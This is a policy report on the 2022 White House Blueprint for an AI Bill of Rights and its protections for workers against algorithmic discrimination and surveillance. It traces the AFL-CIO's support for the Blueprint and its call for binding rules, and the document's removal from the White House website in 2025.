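# The AFL-CIO and the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

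## What the Blueprint offered workers

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on October 4, 2022, under President Biden. The white paper sets out five principles for the design and use of automated systems, from hiring software to medical diagnostic tools. It matters to workers because employers increasingly use such systems to hire, monitor and fire people. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, is known as a supporter of the Blueprint. The document disappeared from the White House website in January 2025, when Biden left office.

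Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. OSTP describes its role as coordinating policy between agencies and helping to review federal research budgets. It does not inspect workplaces, write employment rules or fine employers.

The project began in October 2021, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022). (EPIC is the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group in Washington.) Over the following year OSTP co-hosted six panel discussions, one of them on employment, education and housing. It asked for written comments on biometric technologies, such as face recognition, and received 130 responses. Two listening sessions drew upwards of 300 people, and staff also took emails and held private meetings with companies and civil society groups.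 The resulting Blueprint has a short statement of principles and a much longer technical companion, which gives the reasons for each principle, the practical steps it calls for and examples of existing practice. The principles are:

- Safe and effective systems: developers should consult the people a system will affect, test it before use and keep checking it afterward.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: systems should not put people at an unjustified disadvantage because of race, sex, age, disability or similar grounds.
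- Data privacy: organizations should collect only the data they strictly need, and people should have a say in its use.
- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use and why it produced a result that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put errors right.

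The Blueprint covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. "Automated" includes any software that makes or aids decisions, so an employer's scoring program would count as automated even if it used simple arithmetic and no AI. In an appendix, OSTP listed workplace algorithms that inform any of the terms of employment, including pay, promotion, hiring and termination, as well as electronic surveillance and management.

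### Algorithmic discrimination

The Blueprint defines algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" on the basis of race, color, ethnicity, sex, religion, age, national origin, disability, veteran status, genetic information or any other legally protected classification. The automated system need only contribute to the outcome. Because the definition includes "impacts," it covers a tool that applies one formula to everybody but screens out one group more than another. An employer can still defend the gap as justified by showing that it reflects a real requirement of the job.

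One of OSTP's examples is a hiring tool trained on data about a company's existing employees, most of them men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's," as in "women's chess club captain." Such a tool can discriminate by sex without data on an applicant's sex because the word works as a proxy, a piece of data so closely correlated with a protected trait that using it has much the same effect as using the trait.

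The Blueprint says employers and software vendors should carry out an equity assessment while designing or buying a system. They should review the input data, its history and the system's accessibility to people with disabilities to see whom the system might disadvantage. The data should represent the communities where the system will run. Employers and vendors should also test for proxies and remove any they find, or at least limit their weight.

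The Blueprint also calls for disparity testing before deployment and at regular intervals during use. The tests should cover a broad set of measures, including how well the system performs for each group and whether its scores are calibrated, meaning that the same score indicates the same likelihood of success for men and women, for example. An employer that finds a disparity should document it and justify any continued use of the system. It should also compare alternative models and choose the one with the least adverse impact. If it cannot reduce the disparity enough, it should reconsider using the system. Employers should give independent evaluators, such as researchers, journalists or outside auditors, access to the system and, whenever possible, publish an impact assessment that includes the test results.

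For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a hiring tool passes 50 of the men and 30 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.30, and their ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate. The tool would have to pass at least 40 women to meet the rule, but it passes only 30. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the tool were equally likely to pass men and women, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be about 7 percentage points, and the actual difference is 20.

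A ratio of 0.6 is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination. The job may require a license that fewer of the women hold. But the tool may instead give higher scores for unbroken years of employment, which have little to do with the work and put anyone who took time off to raise children at a disadvantage.

The Blueprint sets no numerical threshold, which in one respect makes it more demanding than the four-fifths rule. Suppose the vendor has another version of the tool that predicts job performance equally well and passes 48 men and 42 women. The ratio is now 0.875, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Under the Blueprint, the employer should switch to this version but still document the remaining gap and explain why it continues to use the tool.

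The four-fifths rule may not last much longer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, and three other federal bodies adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Guidelines' framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The federal personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, effective July 31. The law firm NT Lakis expected the removal to have limited practical impact on private employers.

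The EEOC plans to go further and rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins pointed out that such an agenda states an agency's intentions and does not change existing law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review noted that no final rule had yet appeared.

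Ending the Guidelines would not repeal the statute behind them, the Civil Rights Act. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argued in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Act's disparate impact provisions still protect workers when the unfair barrier is an AI system. She wrote that the legal question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

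### Surveillance, notice and human review

Automated worker surveillance and management means software that monitors workers, or that assigns, rates, disciplines or dismisses them. The two tend to come together, since management software uses the data that monitoring collects. OSTP gave the example of a company that put AI-powered cameras in its delivery vans to rate its drivers. The system penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers wrongly lost a bonus.

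The Blueprint addresses monitoring mainly under data privacy. Under that principle, nobody should use continuous surveillance at work, or in other settings, where it is likely to limit people's rights, opportunities or access. The technical companion more bluntly calls for no continuous monitoring in physical or digital workplaces, "regardless of employment status." That phrase extends the protection to contractors and gig workers, whom much of US labor law excludes. But OSTP did not define "continuous." An employer could argue that a scanner that logs each package only records the work, while the worker using it might reasonably call eight hours of such records continuous monitoring.

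The Blueprint says that surveillance, even when it is not continuous, should be strictly necessary for a legitimate purpose and proportionate to it. Employers should use the least invasive means, monitor as few people as possible, and tell people beforehand what they will collect and how they will use it. Because OSTP classed employment as a sensitive domain, a system that uses workers' data in ways that might limit their opportunities should also go through ethical review.

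On union activity, OSTP described companies that use software to track employees' discussions about unions, then watch individual employees and intervene in the discussions without their knowledge. The companion has no separate rule about unions; the closest is a general rule against using surveillance to monitor speech, peaceful assembly or association in a way that limits civil rights or civil liberties. OSTP also pointed to an existing federal law that requires employers to report to the Department of Labor what they spend on surveillance to get information about workers or a union in a labor dispute. The law does not restrict the surveillance itself. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power* (2026) later called the practice "algorithmic unionbusting," the use of workplace technology to identify, coerce or oust organizers.

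The principles on notice and human review apply once a system has produced a decision. The Blueprint calls for an explanation, given with the decision or soon after, that reflects the factors that actually led to the result. In sensitive domains, including employment, a person should consider adverse or high-risk decisions. OSTP had in mind a real case in which a large corporation's automated system fired workers with no possibility of human review or appeal.

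### A warehouse worker dismissed on a score

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a warehouse worker carries a scanner that records every item handled and every pause between items. Software turns the record into a weekly productivity score. The score falls below the employer's cutoff three weeks in a row, and the software issues a dismissal notice before any manager reviews the case. Nobody has told the worker how the software calculates the score, and in one of those weeks a conveyor belt was broken for two days.

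If the employer had followed the Blueprint, it would have consulted its workers about the system well before the dismissal and tested it under realistic conditions, where a broken conveyor ought to have come up. It would have asked whether it needed a record of every pause or whether a daily count of items would do. It would have checked whether older workers, pregnant workers or workers with disabilities scored systematically lower.

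Under the Blueprint, a worker scored by software would have known about the score, how the software produced it and who was responsible for it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) cited as a model a California law that requires warehouse employers to give each employee a written description of any quota that applies to them, including the penalty for missing it.

If the employer had followed the Blueprint, a trained person would have considered the dismissal before it took effect. OSTP warned against automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's output, so having a manager merely click "approve" would not be enough. If the worker appealed and won, the employer should apply the new decision throughout its systems and reverse the consequences of the old one, presumably by reinstating the worker. It should also make sure that the next breakdown did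 not lead to the same error.

The Blueprint's protections for workers are mostly procedural. It sets no limit on quotas, although a pace of work that causes injuries could violate its principle that systems should not foreseeably endanger people's safety. An employer who explained a worker's productivity score, made allowance for a broken conveyor and had a manager review the case could still dismiss the worker for being slow.

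### Why neither worker could sue under it

On the day the Blueprint was published, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) described its principles as protections "to which everyone in America should be entitled." But in the legal disclaimer on the Blueprint's second page, OSTP called the document "non-binding" and stated that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy." OSTP added that the text creates no legal right, benefit or defense enforceable against the United States or "any other person," which includes private employers.

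So neither the rejected applicant nor the warehouse worker could sue for breach of the Blueprint. OSTP had no authority to impose duties on their employers and did not try to. Under the disclaimer, an employer also could not defend itself against a discrimination claim by showing that it had followed every step in the Blueprint.

Any claim would have to rest on other law. The applicant could try a disparate impact claim under Title VII, but the warehouse worker has fewer options. The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Regulating AI in the Workplace* explains that no federal legislation explicitly regulates the use of AI in workplaces. Most private employers in the United States may also dismiss people without giving a good reason. The worker might have a claim if the low scores reflected a disability, or if the employer had used them as a pretext for firing a union organizer.

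In its launch statement, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy suggested that workers could use the Blueprint to argue for better conditions and that policymakers could write its measures into law.

### The worker organizations OSTP consulted

The appendix to the Blueprint lists the organizations that took part. The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, which left the AFL-CIO in 2005, responded to the request for comments on biometrics. So did Coworker, a group that helps employees campaign at their workplaces. Coworker is also on the list of meetings, along with the Awood Center, United for Respect, the Warehouse Worker Resource Center and the Labor Center of the University of California at Berkeley. Businesses took part in greater numbers. The US Chamber of Commerce, Microsoft and Google are on both lists, and Uber and the hiring software company HireVue submitted comments.

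Neither list includes the AFL-CIO or any national union that belonged to it. They could still have had contact with OSTP, which did not name the people who attended the listening sessions or wrote in by email. But the published record does not support the idea that the federation helped draft the document.

The AFL-CIO (American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations) represents 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers. Its affiliates include the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers. Affiliates negotiate their own contracts and take their own positions, so a statement by one of them does not commit the federation. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, created its Technology Institute in 2021, the year OSTP began work on the Blueprint. The institute works with unions, government, universities and employers on how workers can share in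 the benefits of new technology and what protections they need.

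## What the AFL-CIO's support consisted of, and its case for binding rules

The clearest evidence that the AFL-CIO supported the Blueprint is a joint letter to two senators, apparently from the spring of 2024. In it, the federation's Technology Institute and four other organizations wrote that the values in the Blueprint "must be upheld." There is no known statement in which the AFL-CIO welcomed the Blueprint when it was published in October 2022. During 2023 and 2024, the federation spoke mostly about other government action on AI and repeatedly stressed the need for laws and bargaining rights.

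### The record before the Senate letter

On October 17, 2022, about two weeks after the launch, the White House (2022) published a collection of praise for the Blueprint. The 20 people and organizations quoted included members of Congress, civil rights groups and two software trade associations, but no union. The absence of a union is weak evidence, since White House staff chose whom to quote.

The collection did include Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a civil rights coalition whose letterhead lists the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler. In June 2023 the coalition sent the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, a comment titled *Urging the NTIA to strengthen AI accountability standards and enforcement*. In it, the Leadership Conference (2023) spoke favorably of implementing the "AI Bill of Rights."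 The letterhead ties the AFL-CIO to a coalition that backed the Blueprint, but the coalition's comment is not a statement by the federation.

The AFL-CIO gave more practical help with a follow-up to the Blueprint. In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) opened a public inquiry into automated worker surveillance and management. Its *Request for Information* (2023) quoted the Blueprint's line that people "should be free from unchecked surveillance" and presented the inquiry as a continuation of that work. OSTP asked workers whether their employer had told them about the monitoring, whether they knew how the employer used the data, whether it had relied on the data to discipline them, and whether the monitoring had taken place during a union organizing drive.

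OSTP partnered with the AFL-CIO Technology Institute to brief unions on the inquiry. The United Steelworkers (2023), an affiliate representing 850,000 workers, then filed a comment. The AFL-CIO itself is not known to have filed one.

On June 30, 2023, the institute's director, Amanda Ballantyne, attended a White House listening session with representatives of ten unions. They said employers were using AI to track the pace and quality of work, often inaccurately and in ways that harmed workers' mental health. Some also described tools that had eased repetitive or dangerous tasks. In its account of the session, the White House listed the Blueprint among the administration's steps on AI but did not report what any of the union representatives thought of it.

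Shuler met Vice President Kamala Harris in July 2023, as the only union leader among ten guests. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting*, officials and participants agreed on the need for safeguards consistent with the administration's efforts to implement the Blueprint. This is the nearest thing to an endorsement by Shuler in 2023, but the White House chose the wording and attributed the same view to all ten guests.

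### Two letters without the AFL-CIO's signature

On August 3, 2023, while President Biden was preparing an executive order on AI, the Center for American Progress (2023), a Washington think tank, and eight other organizations asked him to make the Blueprint binding on federal agencies and on federal contractors and grantees.

Under their proposal, the government could not use an AI system until someone had shown it to be effective, safe and nondiscriminatory. Agencies and contractors would have to stop using systems that did not meet this standard. Each agency would submit a plan within 90 days and carry it out within a year, with no exemption for law enforcement or national security. The groups argued that checking systems against the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework would not be an adequate substitute.

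The proposal would have reached many workplaces, because the federal government is the country's largest employer and one of its largest buyers of technology. It would not have covered private employers with no federal contract or grant, so a warehouse worker dismissed by such an employer over a productivity score would have gained nothing from it.

No union signed the August letter. On September 5 the Center for American Progress (2023) sent a shorter version with more than 60 signatories. The AFL-CIO did not sign it, but the signatories included two of its affiliates, the American Federation of Teachers and the Communications Workers of America, as well as the Service Employees International Union, which was then outside the federation.

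The letter is evidence only of what its signatories wanted. The AFL-CIO did not sign it, but that does not show that it opposed the demand. It may have been content to leave the matter to its affiliates, or it may have preferred to deal with the White House directly.

### The joint letter to the Senate

Public Citizen's *Joint Letter to Sen. Schumer and Sen. Rounds on AI Guardrails* is the letter that connects the federation to the Blueprint. Its recipients, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, were preparing proposals on AI. The five signatories are the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the Center for American Progress, the Leadership Conference, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge. The last two are advocacy groups concerned with consumer rights and technology policy.

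The letter is undated. Public Citizen said in a press release, *Five Leading Consumer, Workers' Rights and Tech Groups Call for Comprehensive Guardrails*, that it expected the senators to introduce their package "in the coming days," so the letter probably dates from shortly before May 15, 2024, when the senators published their plan.

The signatories wrote that legislation should reflect "fairness, transparency, equality, and accountability," values that they said the Blueprint had underscored. They did not name any bill or ask Congress to enact the Blueprint's five principles. Instead they listed what a package of bills should contain:

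- clear and enforceable guidelines for developing and using AI, including protection for workers from surveillance, monitoring, deskilling and automation;
- safeguards for workers' rights, dignity and safety, with training and other help for those whose jobs AI displaces;
- the right to form and join unions and to bargain collectively over AI at work;
- protection against discrimination by biased algorithms;
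- measures against election disinformation, including deepfakes.

Some of these demands, especially those on discrimination and surveillance, overlap with the Blueprint, but others go well beyond it. The Blueprint included no right to bargain over technology, and its largely procedural protections would not have stopped an employer from replacing workers with a system that was safe, fair and well explained.

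Because the Technology Institute is the federation's own body, its signature carries more weight than an affiliate's. This evidence indicates that the AFL-CIO supported the Blueprint's values and wanted enforceable law that reflected them. The letter does not show that the federation endorsed every provision or campaigned to make the document itself binding.

Bloomberg Law's *AI 'Roadmap' Calls For Action on Key Bipartisan Bills, Policies* (2024) reported that Schumer, Rounds and two other senators published a 30-page policy roadmap on May 15. The roadmap was a plan for later legislation, so it gave workers no new rights. The AFL-CIO praised Schumer for including unions in the discussions behind it. But it also called for "real guardrails" and for laws that would make sure workers' rights "are effectively enforced," in a statement quoted by AFSA, an affiliate that represents school administrators,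 in *AFL-CIO Emphasizes Role of Unions in AI Future Amid New Senate Framework*.

### What the federation said in its own name

The AFL-CIO had taken a similar position in July 2023, when some of the largest technology companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety and transparency. In an AFL-CIO statement, Shuler welcomed the companies' participation but called it "only a first step." She wanted the technology governed by laws that focused mainly on "the protection of workers and consumers."

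Shuler was warmer about Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and President Trump later revoked. The AFL-CIO (2023) called the order "pioneering." *Today's AFL-CIO Press Clips* (Craig, 2023) included Shuler's demand that AI frameworks put human values at their center, "not corporate profits."

In an email to supporters, the AFL-CIO praised three of the order's commitments: workers' safety and fundamental rights, including the right to organize; a "seat at the table" for workers in AI development; and accessible training. It called the order a big step in the right direction, with "still a long road ahead." The email did not mention the Blueprint.

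Democrats had political reasons to show that labor was on their side, so White House accounts of agreement with union leaders warrant some caution. The Washington Times (2023) described an "all-out effort" by the party to win union leaders' support for its AI agenda, and noted that Schumer had included Shuler in a closed-door Senate meeting on AI the week before. Better evidence of the federation's views comes from its own statements, in which it praises the administration but also calls for more.

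The AFL-CIO Technology Institute explained its position in more detail in a written statement for a Senate hearing on September 25, 2024. *Reading the Room* (2025), the hearing record published by the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee, includes the statement. The institute objected that the hearing's subject, preparing workers for AI, was too narrow. It argued that training was important, but that Congress also had to protect workers from bias, unsafe workplaces, "unfettered workplace surveillance" and the loss of privacy.

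The institute wanted the Department of Labor to be heavily involved in enforcing AI rules. It asked who would be liable when a system did harm, and whether workers could understand how their data was collected and opt out. The Blueprint had raised similar questions about explanation and opting out, but the institute made its case without mentioning it.

### The case for binding rules, reconstructed

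The AFL-CIO did not present its case for binding rules as a formal argument. Reconstructed from its statements of 2023 and 2024, the argument runs as follows:

1. Automated systems already harm some workers.
2. Employers choose these systems, usually without giving the people who work under them a say.
3. Voluntary principles give workers no claim against an employer that ignores them.
4. Existing law leaves some of the harms uncovered.
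5. Workers therefore need new statutes and stronger bargaining rights.

Employers' organizations challenged most of these steps, either at the Senate hearing or in their replies to federal inquiries.

### Harms and benefits at work

In its email, the AFL-CIO gave the example of warehouse workers who could not take bathroom breaks because an algorithm had predicted a loss of productivity. For its surveillance inquiry, OSTP collected more examples of monitoring from press reports, such as cashiers timed on each transaction and nurses tracked through their identification badges. It also cited a 2022 New York Times investigation that found that eight of the ten largest private US employers tracked the productivity of individual workers. Private research suggested that the share of large employers using automated tracking tools may have doubled since the start of the pandemic, to about 60 percent.

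These figures show that monitoring is common, and the examples show that it sometimes harms people, but neither shows how widespread the harm is. OSTP evidently lacked good data on this point, because it asked the public for evidence of the effects on pay, health and the ability to organize.

In its reply to OSTP, *Comments Automated Worker Surveillance OSTP Final* (2023), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce concentrated on the benefits of automated worker surveillance. It argued that sensors can detect toxic gases, heat monitors can prevent illness, and analytics can reduce bias by making assessments more objective. The National Retail Federation, in its letter to the Senate HELP Committee, also cited systems that alert tired truck drivers and time records that help ensure workers are paid for all their hours.

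In its Senate statement, the AFL-CIO acknowledged that AI could improve safety but warned that it could also put workers under undue stress by intensifying their work. The same device can do both good and harm. For example, a warehouse scanner may record a worker's hours accurately but also lower the worker's score for two days spent beside a broken conveyor. The AFL-CIO was not asking for a general ban on monitoring, and the benefits are a good reason not to impose one.

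### Who chooses the tools

Employers were adopting AI quickly. At the Senate hearing, Ken Meyer testified for the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), an association of personnel professionals. In a January 2024 SHRM survey of more than 2,300 personnel professionals, 26 percent said their organizations used AI for personnel work. Nearly two-thirds of those organizations had started within the previous year. Of all the organizations using AI for personnel work, 64 percent used it for recruitment and hiring, the most common use, and 25 percent used it in managing performance.

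An applicant or employee can rarely refuse such a tool without giving up the job. In *AFL-CIO President Shuler's Remarks Drafted for Delivery* (Shuler, 2023), a speech for a Harvard conference, the AFL-CIO's president urged companies to involve workers during a technology's research and development. Shuler said the companies that listened were "few and far between."

The Chamber disagreed. It told OSTP that employers adopted new workforce technology only after a "rigorous assessment of the benefits and risks," and that they aimed to be transparent and to discuss it with their employees. In support, it submitted a report based on a survey it had conducted with the consulting firm Deloitte. But the respondents were senior AI researchers, developers and company decision-makers, so the survey could not show whether workers felt consulted. Shuler's speech included no figures either.

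The Chamber also complained that OSTP had given it too little time to collect evidence. On May 24 it and other organizations had asked for 60 more days. OSTP allowed 14, and published notice of the extension only nine days before the new deadline. The complaint seems reasonable, given how many questions OSTP had asked about employers' practices. The short deadline may also partly explain why the Chamber's reply was so general.

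The AFL-CIO's Senate statement described one company that did agree to consult. Under the federation's agreement with Microsoft, affiliated unions and the company could learn together how AI affects people at work. The agreement also included a neutrality framework for organizing, in which an employer generally promises not to campaign against a union. The federation was enthusiastic about the partnership but said it was still working to ensure that Microsoft treated workers with dignity and respect.

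National Nurses United, an AFL-CIO affiliate with nearly 225,000 members, agreed with the federation on the need for regulation and bargaining rights but was much less hopeful about partnerships of this kind. In its own letter for the hearing, it wrote that such partnerships in health care had benefited employers at the expense of patients and staff. It wanted a regulator to test and approve AI before hospitals could use it, and opposed using partnerships as a substitute.

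### Voluntary principles and existing law

The claim that voluntary principles give workers nothing to enforce is the easiest to establish, because the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy stated in the Blueprint itself that the document created no enforceable rights. The Chamber in effect answered that employers were behaving responsibly anyway. Even if most were, a worker whose employer was not would have no remedy under voluntary principles.

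Employers' stronger reply was that workers already had remedies under existing law. The National Retail Federation told the senators that "the current laws on the books are sufficient" to make sure automated systems protect employees. The federation is right that an employer cannot escape the law by using software, since discrimination law applies to hiring algorithms and wage law applies to automated timesheets.

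But a worker can be harmed without being able to show a breach of those laws. The dismissed warehouse worker would be in that position if the broken conveyor alone caused the low scores. The retailers' letter did not address such cases.

At least one business group accepted that existing law could have gaps. In *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called for rules based on risk and for "gap filling of existing laws and regulations," though it may have had different gaps in mind from those that concerned the AFL-CIO.

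On the other side, the Center for American Progress, which signed the Senate letter with the Technology Institute, similarly conceded that policymakers could apply existing law to protect workers from some of the harms of AI, but it thought they still had to strengthen the right to join a union and bargain collectively. The evidence supports this middle position better than the claim that current law is sufficient or the claim that workers have no protection.

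### Statutes, bargaining and the cost of compliance

Gaps in the law do not by themselves show that new statutes would do more good than harm. Meyer told the Senate HELP Committee that state and local rules were creating a "confusing patchwork of obligations," and cited New York City, which in 2023 began regulating employers' use of automated tools in employment decisions. Meyer warned that small and medium-sized businesses might decide not to use AI at all and so fall behind their competitors.

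Meyer's oral testimony included no estimate of the cost, but the concern is plausible. A small clinic may need much the same legal advice and testing as a hospital chain, with far fewer employees over whom to spread the expense. Whether that justifies having no rule depends on the tool. A rule that leads a clinic to give up software that would have rejected qualified applicants has worked as intended, but workers may be worse off if the clinic gives up a useful safety monitor because the paperwork is too expensive.

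SHRM wanted a single federal standard on how employers should try to prevent unlawful bias. So both SHRM and the AFL-CIO were asking Congress to act, though the AFL-CIO wanted a law that also covered surveillance, safety, job losses and bargaining.

Bargaining needs a separate justification, since Congress could regulate AI at work without making it easier to join a union. The AFL-CIO argued for bargaining on the grounds that workers know from experience where a technology is likely to go wrong. Warehouse workers could have warned their employer that the scanner would count a broken conveyor against them. Even without a new statute on AI, a union could also negotiate a contract that barred dismissal based on a score alone, and enforce it through arbitration.

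Unions also wanted to bargain over money. Bloomberg Law's *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says* (2023) reported a speech in which Shuler insisted that the benefits and wealth AI created be "shared by all of us." Even a well-enforced law on bias or surveillance would not achieve that.

The AFL-CIO has an interest in this part of the argument, because stronger bargaining rights would probably bring its affiliates more members, though that does not make the argument wrong. Most private-sector workers in the United States have no union, so a union contract cannot protect them. They would depend on statutes, at least until they organized. The AFL-CIO therefore asked Congress both for direct protections and for the removal of legal obstacles to forming unions. When it adopted its own AI principles in 2025, it listed labor rights and collective bargaining first.

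## The removal from the White House website and what it undid

The Blueprint went offline on January 20, 2025, when the Trump administration replaced the entire Biden White House website, as is usual when the presidency changes hands. The removal took no legal rights from workers, because the Blueprint had never created any. The administration took other steps that mattered more. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day, and over the following months the administration relaxed the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, withdrew guidance for employers and largely stopped pursuing one type of discrimination case.

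### How the Blueprint went offline

The most specific report of the removal is a blog post from January 21, 2025, *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*, which says the Blueprint had disappeared from the White House website the day before.

Official sources indirectly support the view that the Blueprint disappeared along with the rest of the Biden website. According to the Biden Library's *Archived Websites*, the National Archives put a "frozen" copy of the site online at the transition, and the WhiteHouse.gov domain goes to each incoming administration. Capacity Media's *Trump revokes Biden AI rules in favour of 'free speech' development* reported that the page for Biden's AI order also showed an error message on the new site.

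Some of the missing pages drew complaints. *Trump administration shuts the White House's Spanish-language website and social media* (Figueroa, 2025) reported that the Spanish-language site went down within hours of the inauguration. Harrison Fields, a White House spokesman, said staff were still working on the website and would restore the archived content that "went dormant". Fields was answering questions about the Spanish pages, and no Trump official is known to have commented on the Blueprint's removal.

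The Blueprint is still easy to find on the archived Biden White House website, under a notice that it is "historical material." The National Archives' *Archived Presidential White House Websites* explains that White House websites are presidential records.

None of the main orders that undid Biden's policies names the Blueprint. The first, Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025), revoked a long list of orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110 but not the Blueprint. In March, the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025) revoked 18 more items, including a higher minimum wage for federal contractors, but again not the Blueprint. The omission is unsurprising because the Blueprint had no legal force to revoke.

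### Removal, revocation and repeal

Taking a document offline makes it harder to find but does not change its legal status. In April 2025, for example, the Trump administration's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued a memo telling agencies to keep following an older circular on information systems. The circular still binds agencies, even though the memo's link to it leads to the archived Biden website. The Blueprint is on the same archived site, but it was not binding even before its removal.

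An executive order is mainly an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Executive Order 14110, which the AFL-CIO had praised, directed agencies to address the effects of AI on workers and civil rights, among other things. It also required developers of AI systems that posed serious risks to national security, public health or safety to share their safety test results with the government. These instructions lost their legal force when the order was revoked on January 20.

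But Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* noted that the revocation nullified Biden's order without addressing what agencies had already done under it. Three days later, Trump's Executive Order 14179, also published in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review all of those actions and to "suspend, revise, or rescind" any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The review did not cover the Blueprint, which OSTP had published a year before Biden signed his order.

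Repealing a regulation or statute is harder than removing a document from a website. To repeal a regulation, an agency usually has to propose the change, consider public comments and give reasons that can survive a court challenge. The agency can generally withdraw guidance, which explains how it reads the law or recommends good practice, without any of these steps. Only Congress can repeal a statute, and it has not repealed any of the main laws that protect workers from discrimination.

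### The rules for federal agencies

The Blueprint came closest to being binding in March 2024, when OMB issued the memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). OMB only encouraged agencies to draw on the Blueprint, but it required many similar protections. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt them for any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

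The memo protected the federal government's millions of employees as well as the public. OMB presumed that AI affected rights if an agency used it for hiring, pay, discipline, dismissal, workplace surveillance, or tracking how long workers spent on each task.

In March 2025, while OMB was revising the memo, the American Civil Liberties Union led a coalition that asked the administration to keep the memo's safeguards. The ACLU (2025) pointed out that the safeguards had predecessors from Trump's first term, when he had told agencies to protect "privacy, civil rights, civil liberties, and American values" in their use of AI.

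The coalition got part of what it wanted. On April 3 the 2024 memo gave way to OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A statute from 2020 required OMB to issue guidance of this kind, so it could not simply cancel the old memo and leave nothing in its place. The two compare as follows:

| Protection | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and impact assessment before use | Required | Required, except for small pilot programs |
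| Comparing the system's performance across demographic groups | Required | No separate requirement, but agencies must assess effects on civil rights |
| Telling people when AI led to a decision against them | Required | Not among the minimum practices |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Required where practicable | Only in pilot programs, when possible |
| Human review and a chance to appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
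| Workplace surveillance and time tracking | Presumed to affect rights | Not on the list of presumed high-impact uses |

Brookings was right that the overall system continued, since agencies must still test high-impact AI and stop using it if they cannot manage the risks. But several of the protections most relevant to workers became weaker. The old requirements had applied for only about four months when agencies got a new deadline of one year after the memo's release.

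Suppose the warehouse worker dismissed over a productivity score had worked for a federal agency. Either memo would have required the agency to presume that AI used to dismiss people was high-risk. The 2024 memo also applied that presumption to the scanner's tracking of each pause, even if nobody had yet used the record to discipline anyone. Under the 2025 memo, the agency could still classify such tracking as high-impact because of its effect on privacy, but it would not have to presume so.

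Unlike the Blueprint, both OMB memos exclude systems that only follow rules written by people, so they might not cover a score produced by a simple formula. The worker also could not have sued under the 2025 memo, which OMB said created no rights for the public.

### Guidance for private employers

Neither memo applied to private employers. For them, the Biden administration had relied on guidance, and much of it disappeared within weeks. Cullen (2025), in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*, reported that the Labor Department withdrew its best practices in the week of the inauguration, and that the EEOC removed its AI documents on the following Monday, January 27. The law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) listed the missing documents:

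- From the EEOC: advice on testing AI hiring tools for adverse impact, on tools that wrongly screen out people with disabilities, and on wearable devices that track employees' location, heart rate or fatigue.
- From the Labor Department: a bulletin on how AI could lead employers to break wage, leave and other laws, and a guide to best practices for employers and AI developers.
- From the Labor Department's office for federal contractors: guidance on AI and equal employment opportunity.

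The best practices that the Department of Labor announced in October 2024 were the closest successor to the Blueprint for employers in general. They applied principles that the department had published earlier that year under Executive Order 14110. In *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being* (2025), a saved copy of the department's page, Acting Secretary Julie Su wrote that workers should share in the "benefits and rewards" of AI. But like the Blueprint, the principles were voluntary. The department left its October announcement online, with a notice that older news releases may not reflect current policy.

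The EEOC documents were different because they explained binding law. An employer that uses a discriminatory hiring tool is just as liable without them, and the experts Cullen cited advised companies not to change their approach. The loss is mainly practical, since rejected applicants can no longer find a plain explanation on the agency's website of how the law applies to hiring software, and small employers may not realize that the law covers such software at all.

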